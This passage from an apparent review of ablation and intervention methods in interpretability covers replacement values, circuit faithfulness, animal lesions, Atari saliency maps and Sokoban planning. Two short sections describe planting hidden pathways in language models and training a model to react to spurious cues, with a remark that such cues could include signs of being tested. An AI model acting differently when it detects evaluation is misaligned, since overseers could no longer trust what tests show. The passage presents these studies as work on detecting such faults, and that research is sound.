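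This is good evidence against a switch in the units Ahmad and colleagues tested. But they tested only one task, read the answer at a single word, and chose units whose output was related to words for truth and falsity. They also report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit follow the same rule. Gong and colleagues' measurements partly agree, because the eight backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, and their response grew gradually as more name movers were removed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the name "backups" describes the result of one experiment rather than what these heads do in normal operation.

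Other recent results cast doubt on a single explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that layers reduce the effect of the layers just before them, which fits the idea of a standing opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated two kinds of response in the small model Pythia-410M. The study first removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another. The backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, as expected if they counteract the input they had lost. The backup heads hardly responded, so whatever makes them compensate must reach them by a less direct route.

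## What should be removed, and what should be put in its place?

An experimenter who removes a unit from a running network has to replace its output with another number, because the units that receive its signal still use that input in their calculations. Thompson's program, for example, clamped each cell at a random 0 or 1. A unit in a neural network can output almost any number, so the experimenter has far more replacements to choose from, and the unit can look vital or useless depending on which one is used.

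### A unit that always outputs about 5

Suppose the robot that drives to a lamp has a motor unit that adds two signals. The robot turns left if the total is above 5 and right otherwise. The first signal comes from the light sensors and is +1 when the lamp is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The second comes from unit U, whose output stays between 4.9 and 5.1 wherever the lamp is. The total is therefore about 6 or about 4, so the robot always turns towards the lamp.

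Setting U to zero makes the total 1 or −1. The robot then turns right every time and is correct only half the time, so U looks vital. If U is instead set to its average of 5, the totals are 6 and 4 and the robot makes no mistakes, which makes U look irrelevant.

Both results are correct. The robot needs a constant of about 5 from somewhere, but U carries no information about the lamp. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, similarly splits a head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its average removes only the part that varies.

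There are other options. The experimenter can copy in the unit's value from a randomly chosen other input, or from a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect, such as the same sentence with different names. Both are forms of activation patching. The experimenter can also add random noise to the unit's own value. Finally, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the constant that does the least harm:

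a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over inputs x, of L( M(x with A set to a), M(x) )

Here A is the component, M(x) is the intact model's prediction for x, and L measures how far apart two predictions are. They compared the replacements in GPT-2 small on a task that involves completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. The last column of the table gives the loss for the median attention head or MLP layer, relative to the best constant.

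| Replacement | Robot's correct turns, U replaced | Loss in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 9.0 |
| Value from a random other input | 100% | 5.6 |
| Average | 100% | 3.0 |
| Value from a matched input | 100% | 1.1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 1 |
| Own value plus noise (standard deviation 2) | 69% | not compared |

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The best constant already removes all the information the component had about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that constant's to the replacement value itself, an effect they call "spoofing". By this measure, about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing the median component was due to spoofing.

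Replacing a component with the best constant still gives only a lower limit on its importance, because the constant can supply whatever the component contributes equally to every tested input, as averaging does for U. Finding the constant also requires a separate optimisation for every component and task. Matched inputs avoid the optimisation, but someone has to write them, and for many behaviours it is unclear what a matched input would be. They also leave some information in place, since the original sentence and its match share most of their words.

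Noise can make it harder to tell which components are important. In a second experiment, Li and Janson removed the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the activity of five neighbouring attention layers at a time in the larger model GPT-2 XL. When they used noise to remove the subject, the most important group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, and a range of apparently unimportant groups averaged 7.0%. With the best constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, a much clearer difference.

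### States that the network never reaches

If a unit outputs 0 and 10 equally often, replacing its output with the average gives later units a 5, which they never received from it in training. Copying in a value from another run can cause the same problem, because that value may never occur together with the other units' current values, even if each is normal on its own.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how copying a unit's value from one run into another can produce activity that never occurs naturally. In their example, the joint activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius 1. One input produces the activities (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the second unit's value from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.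 They prove that enough such swaps will produce activity outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the units. They also measured such departures in three common intervention methods.

A departure from the model's ordinary activations is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. That pathway may produce the answer the experimenter expected, which would seem to confirm a false explanation.

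To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, including prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which the model had to continue with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen could check whether a successful intervention had depended on a pathway by switching that pathway off.

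In all four models tested on the he/she task, two standard measures of how far an intervention pushes activity from its natural range did worse than guessing at detecting interventions that work by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen did better by holding the later units within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked well when the planted pathway drove individual units out of their normal ranges, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

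Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially prone to this problem. When a search procedure chose which direction in the network's activity to patch, 81–100% of its successes on the he/she task came mainly through planted pathways that drove units out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a search that could not use the directions already known to matter still found interventions that worked on a singular/plural verb task, and about 30% of those relied on out-of-range units. Simple patching therefore seems fairly safe from this error, though the check would miss abnormal combinations of values that are each in range.

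Lesions to an input have the same weakness. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound clips to estimate how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Setting a region of the picture to zero leaves a black patch, and the model can respond to the patch as well as to the loss of the region. The study therefore recommends filling the region with content with similar local statistics. The extent of the removal also mattered, because removing the ventricle from the two frames that doctors had annotated and removing it from the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it.

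### Sudden and lasting lesions in animals

Neuroscientists can silence a brain region for a few hours with a drug or destroy it permanently. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that the two methods can produce opposite results. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then injected a silencing drug into the motor cortex of five of them. The rats' performance collapsed, yet rats in an earlier study had kept the same skill after permanent lesions of a much larger part of the motor cortex.

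One rat underwent both procedures. It failed at the task under the drug, but ten days after a permanent lesion, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as before. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers tried the permanent lesion because an injection had accidentally damaged that rat's brain.

Otchy and colleagues compared silencing a brain region with destroying it in zebra finches. The region, Nif, sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Silencing Nif with a drug reduced the song to something like a young bird's babbling. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the result. But birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang almost normally when they started singing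 again two days later.

In recordings from four birds, activity in HVC fell sharply as soon as Nif was destroyed on one side, then recovered over the following hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. In a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing Nif's input left many neurons too weakly excited to fire, so the song stopped early. When each neuron gradually adjusted its own sensitivity to restore its usual activity, the chain worked again. Nif therefore resembles unit U in that HVC needed Nif's excitation until it had adjusted, but could produce the song without any information from Nif.

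A permanent lesion avoids the shock but gives the rest of the brain time to compensate. *Methods matter*, a review of the two techniques, gives the example of rapid eye movements, which either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can trigger. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Recovery can therefore mean that a region was never essential or that another has taken over its function. For the rats, the first explanation is more likely, because the same idiosyncratic movements returned without practice.

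### Removing and retraining

A lesion to a trained network is nearly always sudden. Apart from self-repair within a single run, the network cannot adjust unless someone retrains it.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) turned retraining into a standard test, called remove-and-retrain. It evaluates methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier:

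1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Remove the highest-ranked share, for example the top 30%, from each image.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new classifier was trained on altered images throughout, so their unfamiliarity cannot explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have held useful information that the rest of the image does not fully replace.

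If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. With three of the ranking methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Those three rankings were probably poor, since removing the pixels that other methods picked out did lower accuracy. But the result also shows how much of a photograph is redundant.

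Retraining creates a new problem because it produces a different network, as with the object detector DETR. Suppose a classifier recognises boats entirely by the water around them. If an experimenter removes the water from every picture and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognise hulls and score just as well. The experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the original didn't use the water. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out more generally that a trained model need not use every informative feature, so the features it ignored remain in the altered data and distort the test. Removal can also add a clue, since deleting exactly the pixels of a boat leaves a boat-shaped hole.

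Remove-and-retrain is therefore a good way to find out what information the data contain. To find out what a particular network uses, an experimenter has to keep its weights fixed and handle the disruption caused by removal in another way, such as by choosing a less disruptive replacement.

### Neurons, connections, directions and features

The experimenter must also decide how much to remove at once. Replacing a neuron's output affects every unit that receives it, while cutting one connection affects only one recipient. In the *Space Invaders* player, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself crippled the network, but removing the whole neuron did almost nothing.

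A third option is to remove a direction, which is a particular combination of many units' activities. Suppose the sum of two units' outputs represents whether a noun is plural, and their difference represents whether a verb is in the past tense. If the outputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Zeroing the first unit leaves 0 and 1, which changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, so it damages both. Subtracting 2 from each of the original outputs leaves 1 and −1. The sum is now 0 but the difference is still 2, so only the information about the noun has been removed.

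For years many researchers thought that single neurons in real networks mixed unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023), an AI company, argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and cited a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of "features", few of which are active at once, so that they could remove one feature at a time. However, this sum only approximates the original activity, so the result of removing a feature may depend on the approximation.

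Evidence from 2026 has made neurons look much better as units to ablate. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activity of a neuron. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata helped discover the best-known supposed example of superposition and now thinks it was a misreading. The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the paper's claim as a working hypothesis.

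*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this view with a different method. The study examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output, and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is simple, but removing it would affect two unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so single-neuron lesions will often show no effect even when the neurons are easy to understand.

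Even when each neuron is understood, the whole mechanism can still be large. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each piece of text and zeroed the others. According to the summary in inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), keeping 7.8% of the neurons in one model's active experts raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

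The case for removing individual neurons is strongest in the MLP layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition still occurs in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs. If so, a neuron is a reasonable thing to remove from an MLP layer, but a direction or learned feature is a better choice in the residual stream.

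The size of the unit removed also affects the conclusions about a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the network circuits behind six tasks in five language models. When they used whole attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 89% of the circuit for one example belonged to the common circuit for its task. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. When they used single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more harm than removing another's, but only about 4% of the circuit for one example belonged to the common circuit. Depending on the unit, a researcher could therefore describe the same model as having general-purpose or specialised parts.

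### How far faithfulness scores move

To test a proposed network circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and check how well the rest performs. The result is its faithfulness. For the task with Mary and John, the usual measure is:

faithfulness = 100% × (correct name's score − wrong name's score, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit scores the correct name above the wrong one by the same margin as the full model does. Above 100% the margin is larger, and below 0% the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

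The first description of GPT-2's circuit for this task reported a faithfulness of 87%. That study replaced each head's output with an average, except at the word positions where the circuit used that head. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. Replacing the signals on individual connections instead of the outputs of whole heads raised the median faithfulness to well over 100%, even though the original hypothesis was about connections. Using values from other sentences instead of averages tended to lower the score, and so did ignoring word positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

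The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's difference is 2 on both. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found a shift in the same direction with the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so a good average may hide poor agreement on individual sentences. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero.

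Even when a network's true mechanism is known, which circuit counts as correct depends on what replaces the removed part. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions. One of these networks calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries the position of each letter, which the calculation needs but which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the network, while copying in its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zeroing but searched for it with copied values, and their three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used copied values for both, all three methods, adapted to work on connections, recovered the circuit perfectly.

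The choice of replacement can also change how good a human explanation looks. For the GPT-2 task, Li and Janson's search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the one people had worked out by hand when the replacements were averages, random inputs or matched inputs. With the best constant as the replacement, the best circuit of the same size as the human one had only 29% less loss. Scores for circuits of learned features can vary even more. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one had a faithfulness of 348% and another 7%.

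Different choices also lead a search to different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. They obtained many different circuits when they varied several search settings at once, including the type of intervention and the way of combining results across examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts alone can produce a substantially different circuit. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable because two circuits with little in common can both reproduce the model's performance on a task, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out.

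Some findings hold across replacement methods. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the study replaced the components' values with values from other inputs, zeros or averages.

### What a careful report should state

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform and to describe their procedure precisely. The description should include the unit removed, the replacement value and the inputs it came from, where and for how long the replacement applied, and whether any retraining followed. The report should also give the formula for the score and show how much the score varies across inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole circuit search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

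A control is just as important, because removing almost anything does some harm. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and all 75 did better than every random set. But a circuit can easily pass this test without being specific to its task, so removing the circuits of other tasks is a useful second control.

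A good report on the robot would be more specific than "unit U is necessary for steering." It would state that zeroing U throughout 200 runs, with the lamp equally often on each side, reduced correct turns from 100% to 50%, and would give the average drop from zeroing other units. It would also state that holding U at its average of 5 had no effect, so the robot needs U's constant output but gets its information about the lamp from elsewhere.

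## Which cues and internal computations do trained agents rely on?

An agent that learns a video game from the screen image can use anything in the image that predicts a good move. Researchers can find out what it uses by altering the image, the game or the agent's network. An experimenter can plant a cue during training and check whether such a method finds it. This tests the method against a known answer, as Jonas and Kording did with their microprocessor.

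### Hints in Atari games

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added a few pixels to the top of every frame of *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* to show which move a strong "expert" agent was most likely to make. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. Only the agents with true hints could succeed by reading the pixels instead of looking at the game. After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

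To find out what the agents were using, they blurred a small patch of a single frame and measured how much the agent's scores for the possible moves changed:

importance of the patch = ½ × sum of the squared changes in the move scores

Repeating this across the frame produces a saliency map, which shows the places that affect the agent's output. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the agents with true hints from the controls. The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched videos of two *Breakout* agents, 11 thought the control agent had the more robust strategy before seeing the maps, and 18 thought so afterward.

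This is good evidence that the method can find a cue. It doesn't show how much the agents' game scores depended on the hints, because each blur affected one frame and Greydanus and colleagues report no games played with the hints scrambled. The agents with true hints may have relied on them only partly, since these agents also responded to the ball in some frames.

Greydanus and colleagues also made maps for agents without a planted cue, so they had no known answer to check these maps against. Their *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, blurring its own paddle affected its output but blurring the ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictability of the game with a precise series of moves. That may be right, but the agent's memory could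 still have held the ball's position from earlier frames. Moving the ball or changing the opponent would have been a more direct test.

### Testing explanations by changing the game

Researchers rarely carry out such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

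They then tested three explanations. A blurred patch creates a picture that the game would never produce, so they changed the game itself. They used versions of Atari games that let an experimenter move objects or reset the score before the game draws an ordinary frame. None of the three explanations held as stated.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but an experiment by Atrey and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If it had, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight became fainter when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

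The other two explanations concerned *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. Enemies seemed to stand out more on the maps when they were close to the player, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, however, distance from the player correlated only weakly with prominence on the map for all five enemies, and the correlation was positive for some and negative for others. Moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed their prominence.

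The *Amidar* maps also highlighted the displayed score, often as strongly as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to help decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues tried freezing the displayed score, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, and replacing it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the maps stayed much the same. The agent therefore depended on the display, and the explanation may be partly right, but the maps could not show which changes to the display would hurt the agent's performance.

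Atrey and colleagues tested one agent per game, and in *Breakout* they measured the saliency map rather than where the agent sent the ball. They conclude only that a saliency map can suggest an explanation and that confirming it takes an experiment.

### A label that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cues would influence a decision that a tool-calling language model makes before its final answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python code. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not directly score the earlier decision.

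In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and to none of the maths problems. One cue was a label that looked like an entry in a web index. Another was a tag containing the word "REFERENCE", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two particular tags. None of these has any bearing on whether a question needs a search. After training, they gave the model each maths problem twice, with and without the cue:

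effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

Adding the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of school-level word problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems from the same source as the training problems. The label had almost no effect on the untrained model or on a model trained without cues, so the trained model learned to rely on it from the labelled questions. The same comparison works for any cue, including signs that somebody is testing the model.

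A drop in accuracy would not have been a reliable warning. On the word problems, the web-index label lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while the instruction about tags lowered it by 11.8.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the link between the tag instruction and the factual questions by adding the instruction to some of the maths problems too. The table gives the cue's effect in percentage points.

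| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Effect on harder maths problems | Effect on word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect almost vanishes between 80% and 70%, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a threshold. However, they tested for this threshold with only one cue and trained one model at each level, so its exact position could be due to chance variation between runs.

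Yang and colleagues also tried cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a code notebook. When they attached these to the maths problems during training, the model ran hardly any more Python on factual questions than a model trained without cues. They think this is because the model had not learned to use Python reliably, so there was no reliable behaviour for a cue to trigger. During training, its accuracy on maths barely moved, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%. The meaning of the cue also seems to matter, because programming cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. Lack of competence with Python is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a comparison of search and Python, which also differ in other ways.

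The remedy was to score the tool calls as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost half a point:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

With this reward, the search rate on maths problems was at most 0.3%, with or without a cue, and accuracy did not fall. Yang and colleagues report these results only for maths, where searching is unnecessary, so it is unclear whether the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

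### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Changing an input doesn't show how the network processes it. If researchers think they know what a part of the network does, they can test this by predicting how the agent will fail when they edit that part. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies, to reach a coin at the end. The agent has no memory and chooses each move from a single image, but it fails on only about one level in 200.

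Hilton and colleagues traced how the activity in a middle layer affected the agent's estimate of its chance of success. They summarised this activity as a small number of directions (combinations of channels) and looked at the game images that activated each one most strongly. One direction appeared to detect buzzsaws and another to detect enemies moving left. To remove a direction v, they changed the weights through which the next layer reads the activity:

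new weights = (I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²) × old weights

I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the weights unchanged. The term subtracted from it removes the part of the activity along v. If the buzzsaw direction carries information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should hit more buzzsaws but should not fail more often for other reasons. The table shows how often each agent failed in 10,000 levels, grouped by what it hit.

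| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The predictions were mostly correct. Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. The enemy edit was less precise, since failures due to enemies moving right also increased, possibly because enemies can change direction.

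For the last row, Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible and tested the unedited agent. It hit buzzsaws on 32.20% of levels, so the edit had produced less than 40% of the effect of being unable to see them. Repeating the editing procedure raised this to about 50% at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. Without this comparison, readers could easily have concluded from the edit's 34-fold increase in buzzsaw hits that it had disabled everything the agent uses to detect them.

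What an agent relies on also depends on how varied its training was. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on a fixed set of 100 levels, and the agents completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62–64% of new ones. In one agent trained this way, the estimate of success rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how long the level lasted. The agent also drew on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated the directions found in agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and generally found them easier to interpret when the agent had seen more levels. Because the ratings were subjective and the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, Hilton and colleagues still consider the link between varied training and interpretable parts "highly unproven".

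### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of neural network called DRC learns to play well by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the game works. It solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move. It may be using that time to plan, but a good set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

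The network has three layers with 32 channels each. Every channel is a grid with the same layout as the board, so its activity at one position can represent something about the corresponding square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in this activity using a three-step procedure:

1. Train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's future behaviour from the activity at each square. One probe predicts in which direction, if any, the agent will next push a box off the square. Another predicts from which direction the agent will next step onto it.
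2. Read the predictions for the whole board as the network computes, to see whether they form routes and whether the routes improve.
3. Alter the activity so that it represents a different route, and see whether the agent follows it.

The probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network itself must have done most of the computation needed to predict its future moves. The routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. But a probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so the third step was essential.

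Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without interference, it took the short route. They then changed the activity at selected squares:

new activity = old activity + the probe's vector for the chosen prediction

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

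| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, the results varied so much that at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded on most levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, because random vectors rarely worked there.

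These levels were handmade and fairly simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar network on difficult standard levels, altering one step of the plan at a time. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's move accordingly in 49.3% of cases. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 82.5%. Edits tended to fail if they would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

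The probe predicted the agent's path fairly well, but changing the predicted direction of the agent itself worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more lenient count. A later study of the same network suggests that this low success rate doesn't mean the network works out the agent's path and then mostly ignores it.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels instead of using probes. They classified 59 as "path channels". In some of these, high activity at a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. Changing the channels for the agent's own path altered its next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% figure understates the channels' influence, because the test included moves that push a box, and the agent's own path doesn't matter for those. The probe was evidently a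 poor tool for altering the path, so its failure was weak evidence about what the network uses.

They also tested whether the path channels store the plan over time. At each step, they set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute the channel's activity from one observation. The channel could still contribute to immediate calculations but could not carry information to the next step. This kept its activity closer to normal than a permanent zero would have.

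Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some of the difference could come from erasing more channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then looked at how the network builds its paths. Certain patterns of weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps so that another path can replace it. This explanation suggested a way to make the network handle longer paths. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though this is only one level. They found similar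 channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it. It is less clear whether the network compares alternative plans before choosing one. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns values to competing plans and found none, but they had low confidence in this conclusion. The 2025 study also left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled.

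### Tasks that should stay the same

The Sokoban researchers used the 37 other channels as a comparison for their lesion. If a system performs many tasks, the tasks that don't need the removed part can also serve as a comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* to study a memory system for a robot. They tested it on 16 tasks that often require the robot to remember something it can no longer see, such as which cover hides a cube or which route a demonstration followed. The trained networks that control the robot stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues designed the memory themselves and already knew what each part was for, so the experiment is most useful as an example of method.

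They made ten removals or other changes, one at a time. For each one, they ran 50 episodes of every task, 800 in total, and matched each episode to one in which the intact system faced the same situation. Before adding up the results, they used the program's code and records of the intact system to predict which tasks each change would affect. The remaining tasks were controls. The table shows how much five of the removals changed success, in percentage points.

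| What they removed | Tasks that should suffer | Change in those tasks | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 2 | −68.0 | −3.4 |
| Count of repetitions | 1 | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Which cover hides which cube | 2 | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Which objects a demonstration used | 3 | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which cover hid which cube in a demonstration | 2 | −28.0 | −2.1 |

Removing the stored route lowered success by an average of 11.5 points across all 16 tasks. This average is misleading because two tasks depend heavily on the route and most of the others don't need it. A similar loss in every task would have suggested that the removal had damaged something more general.

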